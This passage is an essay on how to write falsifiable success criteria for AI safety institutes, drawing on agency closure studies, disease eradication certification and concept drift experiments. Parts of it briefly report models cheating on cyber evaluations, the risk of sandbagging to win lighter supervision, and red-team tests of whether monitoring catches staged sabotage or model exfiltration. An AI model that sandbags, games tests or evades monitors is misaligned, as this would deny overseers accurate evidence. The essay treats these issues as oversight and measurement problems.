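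Lewis instead used the government's official manual to follow agencies created from 1946 onwards. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The 62% is probably not a misprint, since Lewis also writes that 38% of the agencies still existed at the end. Perhaps both percentages come from a slightly different version of the data. The safer figure is 59%, which is still about four times Kaufman's.

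How often agencies end depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a new name alone, or a move of the whole agency into a larger one. By this rule, the American AI safety institute has not been terminated, despite two changes of name, because it has stayed inside NIST.

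The work of most of these agencies continued after they closed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. When it ended the National Biological Service, most of the staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines was unusual in losing its staff and most of its functions. The death rate for government tasks must therefore be a good deal lower than the 59% for organisations.

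Lewis also left out research institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and purely advisory bodies. An AI safety institute mostly does research and gives advice, so its chances of survival could be quite different from those of the agencies he studied.

### When agencies are most at risk

Politics was one of the main causes of closure. An agency's risk of closing in a given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Neither the British nor the American AI institute has a statutory basis, so if the same pattern holds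 for them, both are at higher risk of closure.

An agency's risk of closure also changes with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed Lewis's data without the temporary agencies and found that 227 of the remaining 398, or 57%, had closed. The risk started low, rose to a peak and then declined, whereas an older theory held that new agencies are the most fragile and get safer every year as they gain supporters. Carpenter and Lewis think this pattern arises because politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good. Agencies rarely make the news, and closing one is hard to reverse, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence.

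Carpenter and Lewis are less clear about when the risk peaks. They give five years in their abstract and 12 in their conclusion, and their year-by-year estimates for the second and fifth years are statistically indistinguishable, so "about five years" is a rough figure. An institute founded in 2023 would reach that age in 2028, and the American bill's five-year end date would fall in the same high-risk period for a new centre.

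They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency often costs money at first, for severance pay and moving programmes elsewhere, so politicians who are short of money have less reason to do it than one would expect.

*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether changing their mission helps agencies survive, as it did the March of Dimes. Among 142 independent federal agencies, 74 of which had closed by 2011, changing the mission had no clear effect overall, but the timing mattered. Agencies that rewrote their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about seven times the risk of closure. Those that adapted after the law passed seemed safer.

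This finding is less certain than it sounds, because early changes of this kind occurred in only about 50 of the nearly 4,900 agency-years (one agency observed for one year) in the data. Also, a change counted as early only if a law followed, so some of these agencies may already have been in trouble with Congress.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972, is probably the closest American precedent for an AI safety institute. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Republicans closed it in 1995, after winning control of Congress. A government institute that widens its own remit to stay relevant may be closed sooner as a result.

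### What the closure rates leave out

None of these studies measured whether an agency's problem had been solved. Lewis recorded when each agency began and ended, who held power, whether the country was at war and how high unemployment was, but not the size of the problem the agency dealt with. An agency that finished its work and one that lost a political fight both count as terminations.

Carpenter and Lewis's explanation also leaves out success as a reason for closing an agency. In their mathematical model, politicians close an agency because it defies their wishes, performs badly or has fallen behind better methods.

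Some agencies closed when their problem was at its worst. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed, Congress abolished their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, and divided its regulatory work among other bodies. Congress may have had good reasons to replace a regulator that had done badly, but regulation was still needed.

Other agencies closed partly because people disliked what they published. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered some members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and it also had enemies in the farm lobby and among Southern conservatives. Ezra Taft Benson, President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, abolished it and gave its functions to two other agencies. Lewis does not say whether the forecasts were accurate. Accuracy doesn't affect a count of closures, but it is the most important consideration in judging an institute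 whose main product is warnings.

To find out how often institutions outlive their purpose, researchers would need to record whether each agency closed while its problem remained or stayed open after the problem had gone. A closure rate of 59% could come from a government that closes agencies at the right time or from one that closes the useful agencies and keeps the rest. The figures do refute the claim that agencies live forever, so "it will never close" is a bad argument against creating an AI safety institute, but they can't show that a particular institute has stayed open too long.

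### Do AI safety bodies need alarm?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI safety researchers of perpetuating the problem they work on. He argued that a whole profession now makes its living from predicting doom, and that people should judge its statements with that in mind. The same argument applies to government institutes, which have budgets to defend.

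Andreessen has a stake too, as an investor in technology companies that regulation could hurt. That doesn't answer the charge, of course.

Some of the people this argument describes accept part of it. METR's founder, for example, has admitted to conflicting incentives. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, which makes it less likely to reassure the public in order to please a company. But this policy doesn't protect against bias from depending on donors who give because they fear AI, and who might lose interest if METR kept reporting that there was little to worry about.

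The employees who quit their companies over safety have a stronger reply, because they lost money by raising the alarm. Their sacrifice is good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people often overestimate dangers.

Institutes also have incentives to play dangers down. Britain's institute needs to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Governments that hope for economic growth from AI don't always welcome bad news about it, and the fate of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics shows what can happen to forecasters with powerful enemies. It is hard to say whether all these pressures, on balance, lead an institute to overstate dangers or understate them.

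### How to tell perpetuation from a growing danger

The most useful check is to keep the definition of the danger fixed. This was easier with polio, because people outside the foundation could count the cases, and the count fell regardless of what the foundation said. An AI institute could come close by running the same tests on every new model and publishing all the results. If scores on the original tests keep rising, the models are becoming more capable. If scores are flat and the institute's warnings grow only because it keeps adding new categories of risk, the critics have a point. Some of the new categories may still be real, so someone outside the institute should check whether they meet the same standard as the old ones.

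Forecasts provide another check. An institute that depends on alarm is likely to overestimate more often than it underestimates, while an honest forecaster is likely to err in both directions. Forecasts of what models will be able to do are a better test than forecasts of disasters, because a disaster warning can lead people to prevent the disaster and then look like a false alarm.

Outsiders can also check whether an institute publishes its reassuring results. The public learned of the British institute's reassuring result for Gemini Ultra, for example, through TIME's unnamed sources. An institute that wants to rebut the charge should publish reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones and sometimes end a line of work because the risk turned out to be small. Nobody should demand a quota of reassuring results, however, because there may be few in a period of real danger.

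It helps to consult people who lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate a risk. An insurer that exaggerates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks will lose customers to cheaper rivals, and one that underestimates it will pay out too much in claims. If insurers' prices rose along with an institute's warnings, that would be better evidence of the risk than another report from the institute. This check would work only for harms common enough to insure, which excludes the worst ones.

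For cyber abilities, the evidence already supports the claim that the danger is growing more than the charge that institutions are perpetuating themselves. The British institute's measure of task length has risen quickly, and so has the number of AI-assisted attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute and the centre are both government security bodies, so confirmation from outside government would still be valuable. There is no comparable series of measurements for loss of human control, so both claims are hardest to test there.

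## Writing a success criterion that can fail

A completion criterion is useful only if the institution could fail it. Many tasks in a safety mandate can have such a criterion, but the standing functions can't, so drafters have to separate the tasks from the functions before writing criteria.

### Finite tasks and standing functions

Public health specialists have had to make this distinction carefully, because "beating a disease" can mean very different things. In March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradicating diseases, discussed a series of increasingly ambitious goals. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* defines each goal partly by whether the work can stop once it is reached.

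| Goal | What people have achieved | Can the work stop? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Less disease, down to a "locally acceptable level" | No | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of a disease | No cases in a defined area | No | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with a specific germ in a defined area | No | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | Yes | Smallpox |
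| Extinction | The germ no longer exists, even in laboratories | Yes | None |

A country that stopped vaccinating because it had no measles would soon have measles again. For each task in an AI mandate, drafters can ask whether the problem would also come back if the institute reached its target and then stopped.

Testing new models is a form of control, because the danger would return if the testing stopped. Getting every AI company in a country to fix a particular weakness would be closer to elimination than to eradication, because a later model could have the same weakness. It is hard to think of an AI danger that anyone could eradicate. One of Dowdle's three main signs that a disease can be eradicated is that the germ depends on humans and has no other animal host. A dangerous AI model with public weights can survive in many places, because anyone can keep a copy.

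Building a test method and answering a research question are finite tasks, more like developing a vaccine than controlling a disease. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has completed several of each. In March 2026 it published a benchmark, or standard test, of whether AI agents can break out of the sealed computer environments that researchers run them in. In October it reported on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information.

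Some tasks include both work that ends and work that continues. The institute released Inspect, its software for running tests, in April 2024, but somebody still has to keep it working as models change, and a charter could easily overlook that standing function. Answers can also go out of date. Another of AISI's October studies found that removing dangerous material from the training data of publicly downloadable protein models was effective at making them safer, but the effect might not last if someone trained the models further. A research question therefore needs to specify a date or a list of models, or nobody can ever call it answered.

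An AI safety institute could be as permanent as an aviation authority and still say which of its tasks it has finished. One objection to setting a success criterion is that AI safety, like aviation safety, is never finished. Airlines buy new aircraft, old ones wear out, and a long run without a crash is a reason to carry on with whatever prevented the crashes. The comparison is a good one, and it probably understates the problem, because AI models change much faster than aircraft. But a lot of aviation safety work does end. Crash investigators publish a report and close the case, and a regulator that orders airlines to replace a faulty part can count the aircraft that still have the old one.

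The sorting needs plain words, and public health's disputes over definitions are a warning here too. Within a year of the Dahlem Workshop, a working group at a conference in Atlanta wanted to change the definitions again. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the group thought that control "should be quantified". CDC's *Comments and Discussion Following Workgroup Reports* records that another group objected to the phrase "elimination of a disease as a public health problem" and thought that "control" was a perfectly respectable term.

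Their objection was reasonable. The Carter Center's *Program definition* describes this kind of "elimination" as control down to an arbitrary level, such as fewer than one case of leprosy per 10,000 people. A country of 60 million could meet that target with almost 6,000 cases. The target is useful because a country can fail to reach it, but most people take "elimination" to mean zero. A minister who announced that an institute had "eliminated AI risk as a national security problem" would mislead the public in the same way, even with good figures.

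### How much depends on the word "solved"

Researchers mean different things by "solving" the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If a charter made solving it the single condition for success, the institution's closing date could move by decades depending on which meaning the charter used. OpenAI set itself a goal of this kind in 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve the problem for superintelligent AI.

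In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost every intellectual task. Such an AI "goes rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended. In a "loss of control", rogue AIs become the most powerful force in the world, and humans either die or lose their influence.

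On this account, people have solved the problem once they have built superintelligent agents, no loss of control has occurred, they can safely get these agents to use their main beneficial abilities, and they have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as help with curing diseases. People who have built such agents but can safely use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, have merely *handled* the problem. Those who never build them have *avoided* it, which Carlsmith thought was the world's position in early 2025.

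Carlsmith also describes five stricter standards but chooses not to use them. "Near-term safety" would mean avoiding loss of control for roughly the first few decades of superintelligence, and "permanent safety" would mean avoiding it forever. "Safety at all scales" would require people to be able to build the most powerful AI possible without losing control of it, and "fully competitive safety" would require them to do this while keeping pace with extremely reckless rivals. "Complete alignment" would require an AI to share all the values people would hold after reflecting as fully as they could.

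Suppose a law told an institute to close once the alignment problem was solved. On Carlsmith's main definition, the institute could close while a rogue AI was already loose, because one careful company might have solved the problem too late or have too little power to help. Carlsmith says that solving the problem in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. If the law required permanent safety, the institute would never close. If it counted avoiding the problem as success, the institute would already have succeeded in early 2025.

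The essay defines a technical problem and was never meant as a charter, so none of this is a fault in it. But even a careful author's definition can change. In earlier notes with the same title, Carlsmith required only that people be able to get "some significant portion" of the benefits from superintelligent agents, while the later essay requires that they be able to get the main ones. Lawyers could dispute at length how much these two requirements differ.

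### Seven things to write down

A criterion is much harder to argue over if it specifies the quantity, the threshold, the systems covered, the time window, the search effort, the judge, and the result that would count as failure.

The earlier criterion for a town's lead pipes has only some of these elements. It specifies a quantity (the lead reading), a threshold (the legal limit), the taps covered and a time window (two annual surveys), and it implies what would count as failure. But it doesn't say how many taps the surveyors must test or who employs them, so a water company could meet the criterion by testing three taps in its own offices.

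Search effort is the easiest part to forget, and it matters a great deal for AI. Testers usually cap how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising these caps changed the agents' measured ability and how fast AI appeared to be progressing. A criterion that requires testers to find no dangerous ability, without stating how hard they must look, gets easier to meet as the testing budget shrinks. Search effort also includes human expertise. AISI has cyber experts probe models by hand because its quick automated tests often miss the full extent of what a model can do.

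The institute's research agenda also includes a vague aim. One team investigates whether the most advanced AI systems have "sufficient control mechanisms and alignment", given their capabilities. "Sufficient" has no number attached, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same results meet the condition.

A second vague aim comes from outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The statement deserves credit for including a completion criterion, but "broad" and "strong" each need a numerical threshold.

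The next table rewrites both aims. All the numbers are illustrations, and a real drafter would have to defend each one.

| Part | Sufficient control of AI agents | Lifting a ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a developer's monitoring misses | Share of an expert panel that judges a development plan safe, and share of adults who support going ahead |
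| Threshold | At most 1% | At least 90% of the panel and 60% of adults |
| Systems covered | All AI agents that five named developers use in their own research | One published plan for one AI system |
| Time window | Every quarter for two years | Two rounds, a year apart |
| Search effort | Twelve weeks a quarter for testers who know how the monitoring works, with enough computing power that doubling it no longer helps them | Six months for paid critics, with full access to the test results, before each vote |
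| Judge | A panel with no members from the institute or the developers | Science academies for the experts, a national statistics office for the public |
| Failure | More than 1% missed in any quarter, or one missed attempt to copy a model out of the company | Either share falls short in either round |

The first rewrite describes an exercise that people could carry out. In July 2026 AISI reported that its Control Red Team had been attacking the internal monitoring systems of frontier AI companies to see what got past them. But human testers might not think of the sabotage that a very capable AI would attempt.

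The rewrite also leaves out alignment, which is half of the original aim. In the agenda, "alignment" concerns whether AI systems would try to cause harm, but staged attacks measure only whether anyone would notice an attempt. Calling the number a measure of both would be misleading. Alignment needs its own criterion, and if nobody can write a good one yet, the charter should say that this part of the work has no end state for now.

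Even after the criterion was met, the quarterly checks would have to continue, probably on a smaller scale, because this is control in the Dahlem terms. The special programme to get monitoring up to standard could end. A research team asked to *find out* whether control is sufficient has a different task, which is finished when the team has a well-supported answer, even if that answer is "no". Drafters should keep the two tasks separate, or staff who find that control is insufficient will look as if they have failed.

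### Turning a consensus into a number

The superintelligence statement is harder to rewrite because both of its conditions are about opinions. Opinions can be measured, but experts can agree and still be wrong, and an advertising campaign could raise public support without making anything safer. The experts would also have to judge a system that nobody is allowed to build, using evidence from weaker systems. The table includes paid critics because a panel that reads only a company's own account of its plan might reach a consensus too easily.

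Whoever chooses the panel could decide the result before anyone votes. A government that wanted to lift the ban could appoint optimists, and one that wanted to keep it could appoint people who would never agree to lift it. The rule for choosing members therefore has to be public before there is a plan to judge. The rule might be to draw names at random from researchers who have published on AI in the previous five years, leaving out anyone whose employer would profit.

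For public support, the wording of the survey matters almost as much as the threshold. A comment below *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites polling from the time in which 64% of people thought, roughly, that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% aren't necessarily permanently opposed to superintelligence. Many might change their minds if the experts did, so the second condition could depend on the first. The question "Should this project go ahead?" would be easier to interpret, and the same question should appear in both rounds.

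The petition had to attract signatures from people who disagree about nearly everything else, and requiring 90% of a panel to agree would probably have lost some of them. This is a good reason for a petition to be vague, but a law with the same wording would let whoever held power when the question came up decide what "broad" means. The statement also says only that the ban should not end *before* the two conditions hold, so even a precise version would allow the ban to continue for some other reason.

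### Keeping the definition still

The people who apply a criterion can slowly change what they count, even if the criterion is precise. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people do this without intending to.

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group, for whom the share stayed at half, showed no such change.

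The effect appeared again when the researchers truthfully told 39 new students whether blue dots would become rarer. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of those a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The effect persisted in both groups. By the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instructions, but if anything it was larger in students who were asked to be consistent without a bonus.

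The same thing happened with less trivial judgments. In one experiment, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each one was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students began to reject borderline proposals they would have approved at the start.

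Levari and colleagues concluded that well-meaning people may fail to notice that their efforts have succeeded. At a safety institute, this would make the problem seem to persist even if nobody had a motive to prolong it. As serious failures became rare, staff would start to treat smaller ones as serious, and the number of "serious" failures in the annual report would hardly fall.

The drift can also go the other way, which is probably the more urgent concern in 2026. When the researchers made blue dots *more* common, students started to reject dots they had previously called blue. Evaluators who see alarming behaviour in every new model may likewise come to regard it as ordinary. A fixed definition guards against both this complacency and exaggeration.

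### Trained evaluators and written rubrics

The effect is probably smaller in a testing institute. The students were not specialists, had no written definition of "blue" or "threat", and saw each dot or face for half a second. Evaluators can reread a transcript and compare it with a written scoring guide. Many of their results also need little judgment, such as whether a model took over the test network. But time pressure can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared with the research proposals, which stayed on the screen until the student decided.

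A later experiment suggests that feedback matters more than care or effort. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged dots twice, once without feedback and once with an immediate message about whether each answer was right. In results from 51 participants, the original effect appeared without feedback as blue dots became rare, but reversed with feedback. People then missed more of the blue dots, including some of the bluest.

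This reversal resembles a well-known problem among radiologists and airport security staff, who are more likely to miss tumours and weapons when these are rare. Lyu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches when matches were rare if they received feedback, but showed no drift in either direction without it. Training may well protect against an expanding definition, but one experiment on fingerprints is weak evidence about people who evaluate AI. Feedback doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it can lead people to miss rare cases, and an institute that overlooks a real danger makes a worse mistake than one that expands its definition of danger.

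An institute can redefine some parts of its job more easily than others. To test whether models help with crime, the AI Security Institute has used another AI model to sort their answers into "Substantial, Unsubstantial, or Refusal". Changing the grading model or its instructions could move the line between the first two categories. The list of risks that an institute studies is even easier to change, because no scoring guide determines what belongs on it.

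Lyu and colleagues discuss a remedy from medicine, slipping a few cases with known answers into an expert's normal work. With little extra work, an institute could do the same each year by mixing fifty transcripts from its first year, with their original scores hidden, into the pile that evaluators are scoring. Higher danger scores than the originals would show that the definition had expanded, and lower scores would show that it had shrunk. The same check works on an AI grader. Lyu and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well such occasional feedback corrects people's judgment, but the check would at least reveal the drift.

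When an institute has good reason to change a definition, it should give the new definition a version number and rescore a sample of old cases under both versions. Readers of its reports could then see how much of any rise in the reported figures came from the models and how much from the new wording.

### Tests that wear out

Tests become too easy for new models faster than people's judgment drifts. The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. A newer version later cleared every range the institute then had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

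The institute built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Faisal reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

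These results are a limited guide to real attacks. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions, and real companies may have staff watching for intruders, which the institute's ranges have lacked. But the results are strong evidence that the underlying ability has grown quickly, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

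A test that every new model passes can no longer show which of them is more capable, so the institute has to replace it. But a new test can change the goal unnoticed. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If a criterion had required every model to score below 50% on ExploitBench, switching to the rebuilt version would have turned a failure into a pass without any change in the model.

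The lower score may be more informative. Perhaps the model saw the older flaws in training, or the recent ones are simply harder. Running some earlier models on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, and the following rule for replacing a test includes this step.

1. Write the criterion about the ability, and name the test only as the current way to measure it.
2. Decide in advance when a test is worn out, for example when models from two developers each pass it in nine runs out of ten.
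3. Run the old and new tests on the same models, including some that failed the old one, and publish both sets of results.
4. Have someone outside the test-building team set the new threshold before the newest model takes the test, so that models in the overlap get the same verdict from both tests.
5. Let earlier failures stand, whatever the new test shows.

The last point implies that each range needs its own criterion. Suppose the criterion had been that no frontier model can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help. Mythos Preview would have shown in April that this was false, and results on a harder range could not make it true again. Zero Energy would need a separate criterion about well-defended networks, which would have failed in December. If AISI had instead swapped one range for the other under the old criterion, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy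 would have looked like good news. AISI did not do this, and described Zero Energy from the start as a different and harder test.

Some measures stay useful longer than any single test. One is the institute's estimate of task length, measured in the hours human experts would need. The institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025, and at 4.7 months in February 2026 for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Because hours of expert work are comparable across tests, the institute can add longer tasks without restarting the series. But it has to keep finding such tasks and paying experts to attempt them, which gets expensive when a task takes weeks.

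The 4.7-month figure was also based on a limit of 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this detail, someone could mistake the effect of a higher limit for an increase in danger.

### When budgets depend on the measure

Writing a success criterion that can fail gets harder once money depends on the result. A measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target, even if no one lies. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

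Suppose a government decides to halve an institute's budget when AI companies' monitoring misses less than 1% of the testers' sabotage attempts. The companies would welcome fewer inspections, so they would train their monitoring on the kinds of attack that the testers use. The share missed would fall, but unfamiliar attacks might get through as often as before. To protect their budget, the institute's staff could give the testers more time or computing power, which is easy to justify on scientific grounds, and the share would rise again. After a few years, the share would mostly reflect which side had more influence over the test.

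Models can also make test scores misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test looks more capable at the task than it is, although the cheating may be worrying in its own right. The institute has also studied how to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If low scores led to lighter supervision, a model seeking more freedom could get it by sandbagging.

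It is safer to pay for the work and keep the result out of the budget formula. The institute would get the same money for a quarter's testing whether it found ten missed attacks or none, and a low number would lead to a review of the programme, not an automatic cut. The testers should also keep some of their attacks secret and change them regularly, so that companies can't prepare for them. The search effort needs to stay fixed between reviews. If the testers think they need more computing power, they can run the tests at both the old and new levels and publish the difference in results.

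## How much evidence shows that a problem is over

"No cases for two years" is a falsifiable criterion, but it is good evidence that a disease has gone only if somebody would have noticed a case. Before countries could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox, health officials had to decide how long to wait and how hard to look for cases. An AI safety institute has to make the same decisions before it claims a danger has passed, although instances of that danger are much harder to count than smallpox cases.

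### How officials certified the end of smallpox

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia, where the patient developed a rash on 26 October 1977. In December 1979 a commission of scientists signed a declaration that the world was free of the disease, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted this the following May. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, describes how they became sure.

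A country needed at least two years without a case, under active surveillance, before anyone could certify it free of smallpox. A group of WHO experts chose two years in 1967 with little discussion, and according to the history, the choice was arbitrary. Later experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks after officials thought the virus had stopped spreading, but all within 10 to 34 weeks, well under two years. WHO's smallpox staff eventually thought one year would be enough after a strong campaign, but kept two to be safe.

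A period without reported smallpox cases would have proved little by itself, because some officials had good reason not to report them. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case risked punishment, since it suggested that the officer's vaccination campaign had been poor. In 1971 WHO learned of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal only because an American epidemiologist spotted smallpox patients in a television news film.

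WHO therefore insisted on searching for smallpox cases. In the last countries to eliminate the disease, including India, Bangladesh and Somalia, workers searched the whole country house by house several times. Elsewhere, search teams usually tried to visit communities containing at least 20–25% of the population. Other staff then checked the teams' work by revisiting a random selection of those places.

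WHO raised its reward for reporting a smallpox case to $1,000 in 1978, and nobody ever collected it. The reward also helped check whether the campaign was reaching villages. The amount changed from time to time, so a villager who knew the current figure had evidently heard from the campaign recently. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested more than 4,000 specimens in each of 1978 and 1979, compared with 288 in 1974, and found no virus in any taken after October 1977.

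In western Africa, teams checked whether smallpox was gone by examining the faces of children up to the age of 15 for pockmarks. Some of the older children had caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scars probably hadn't looked properly. A scar on a child born after the last known case would have meant that the virus had survived. Where the local strain rarely left scars, officials checked whether health workers were finding chickenpox cases, since people sometimes confused the two diseases. Health workers who found most chickenpox cases would probably have found smallpox too.

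Certification then went country by country. WHO decided that 79 countries needed special measures. International commissions certified 63 of them, and experts assessed the other 16 through visits or detailed reports. The first commission, for South America in 1973, went through the records in a "rather cursory and superficial manner". Its chairman was a senior health official from Brazil, the main country under examination. For Indonesia the next year, WHO invited members from Australia and Malaysia, which would be in danger if smallpox remained there. One arrived believing that there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed the doubt, because others would be more likely to believe a sceptic who had been convinced.

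The commissions that certified smallpox eradication could examine only a tiny part of each population, so they asked whether local surveillance would have found smallpox if there had been any in the previous two years. An AI safety institute can likewise ask whether its tests would have found dangerous behaviour if there had been any. Without an answer, a report that the tests found none means very little.

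### Polio and the infections nobody sees

The end of polio is harder to certify, because most infected people have no visible symptoms. Type 1 of the virus paralyses about one in 200 infected people who have no immunity, according to *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*. The chance that *n* such infections paralyse nobody is therefore (199/200)^n, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 598.

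The virus has to infect about 600 people before there is a 95% chance of at least one visible case. The figure is about 3,000 for type 3 and 6,000 for type 2, which paralyse a smaller share of the people they infect. Vaccination makes the virus even harder to detect, because vaccinated people are protected from paralysis but can still catch the virus and may pass it on.

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations of a population of 200,000 to estimate how long to wait before concluding that polio is gone. After two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that the virus was still spreading silently could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to reach 95% certainty that the virus had gone. Even after five years, the chance that it was still spreading could be between 0.1% and 1%.

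The two years that gave WHO a wide margin for smallpox would have been dangerously short for polio. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019) explain in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* that the polio programme required at least three years without a detected case. Eichner and Dietz had assumed that every paralysed patient would be reported, as Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*. But real health systems miss patients. Type 3 virus turned up in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no reported cases from 1997 to 2003.

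### Nigeria's two clean years

Nigeria recorded what looked like its last case of wild polio in July 2014, and in August 2015 WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries. Then, in July and August 2016, polio paralysed four children in the north-eastern state of Borno. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of the children's viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013, which means the virus had been spreading there unnoticed for a long time.

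An armed insurgency had kept polio workers out of about half of Borno's settlements. The usual indicators barely showed this gap. Doctors look for polio by testing every child with sudden paralysis, which has many other causes, and most Nigerian districts were reporting at least ten times the target number of such children. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* reports that many people in the programme also believed the unreachable communities were too small and scattered to sustain the virus.

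Nightingale and colleagues later calculated how much evidence the 23 clear months had provided that the virus was gone. They estimated that the whole surveillance system, including sewage tests, had only a 5–9% chance each month of detecting the virus if it survived at a low level in at least one district. They started with a 50% probability that the virus was gone and updated it after each clear month.

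A simple calculation roughly reproduces the full model's answer of 85%. If the monthly chance of detecting a surviving virus is 7%, the chance of missing it for 23 months in a row is 0.93^23, or about 19%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the virus has gone is then 1/(1 + 0.19), or about 84%. The starting point matters a lot, since someone who began 20% confident that the virus had gone would have reached only 57%.

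Nightingale and colleagues see the result as support for their model, since officials following it would have kept waiting. But the support is modest, because an estimate of 85% is compatible with either outcome, and the model's estimates depended on how common an infection the system was supposed to detect. When they set this at one infection per 10,000 children instead of one per 100,000, the model gave a high probability by the middle of 2015 that the virus had gone, when it had not.

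Waiting longer doesn't show that a problem is over if monitoring can't detect it. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a poorly vaccinated group with no contact with the rest of the population. When health workers had a 10% chance of detecting each case in the group, it took almost six years to become 95% confident that the virus had gone. If they had no chance of detecting a case, they could never reach that confidence by waiting.

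The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* reports that the polio programme's certification commission has since recommended replacing the fixed three years with a flexible period based on conditions in each area. This fits the evidence better, because a year of good searching tells us more than a year of poor searching. But a flexible period is also easier to adjust to get the desired answer. An institute that wanted one for an AI danger would need to publish its estimate of how much its tests miss before it knew the results.

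### What years without a catastrophe can show

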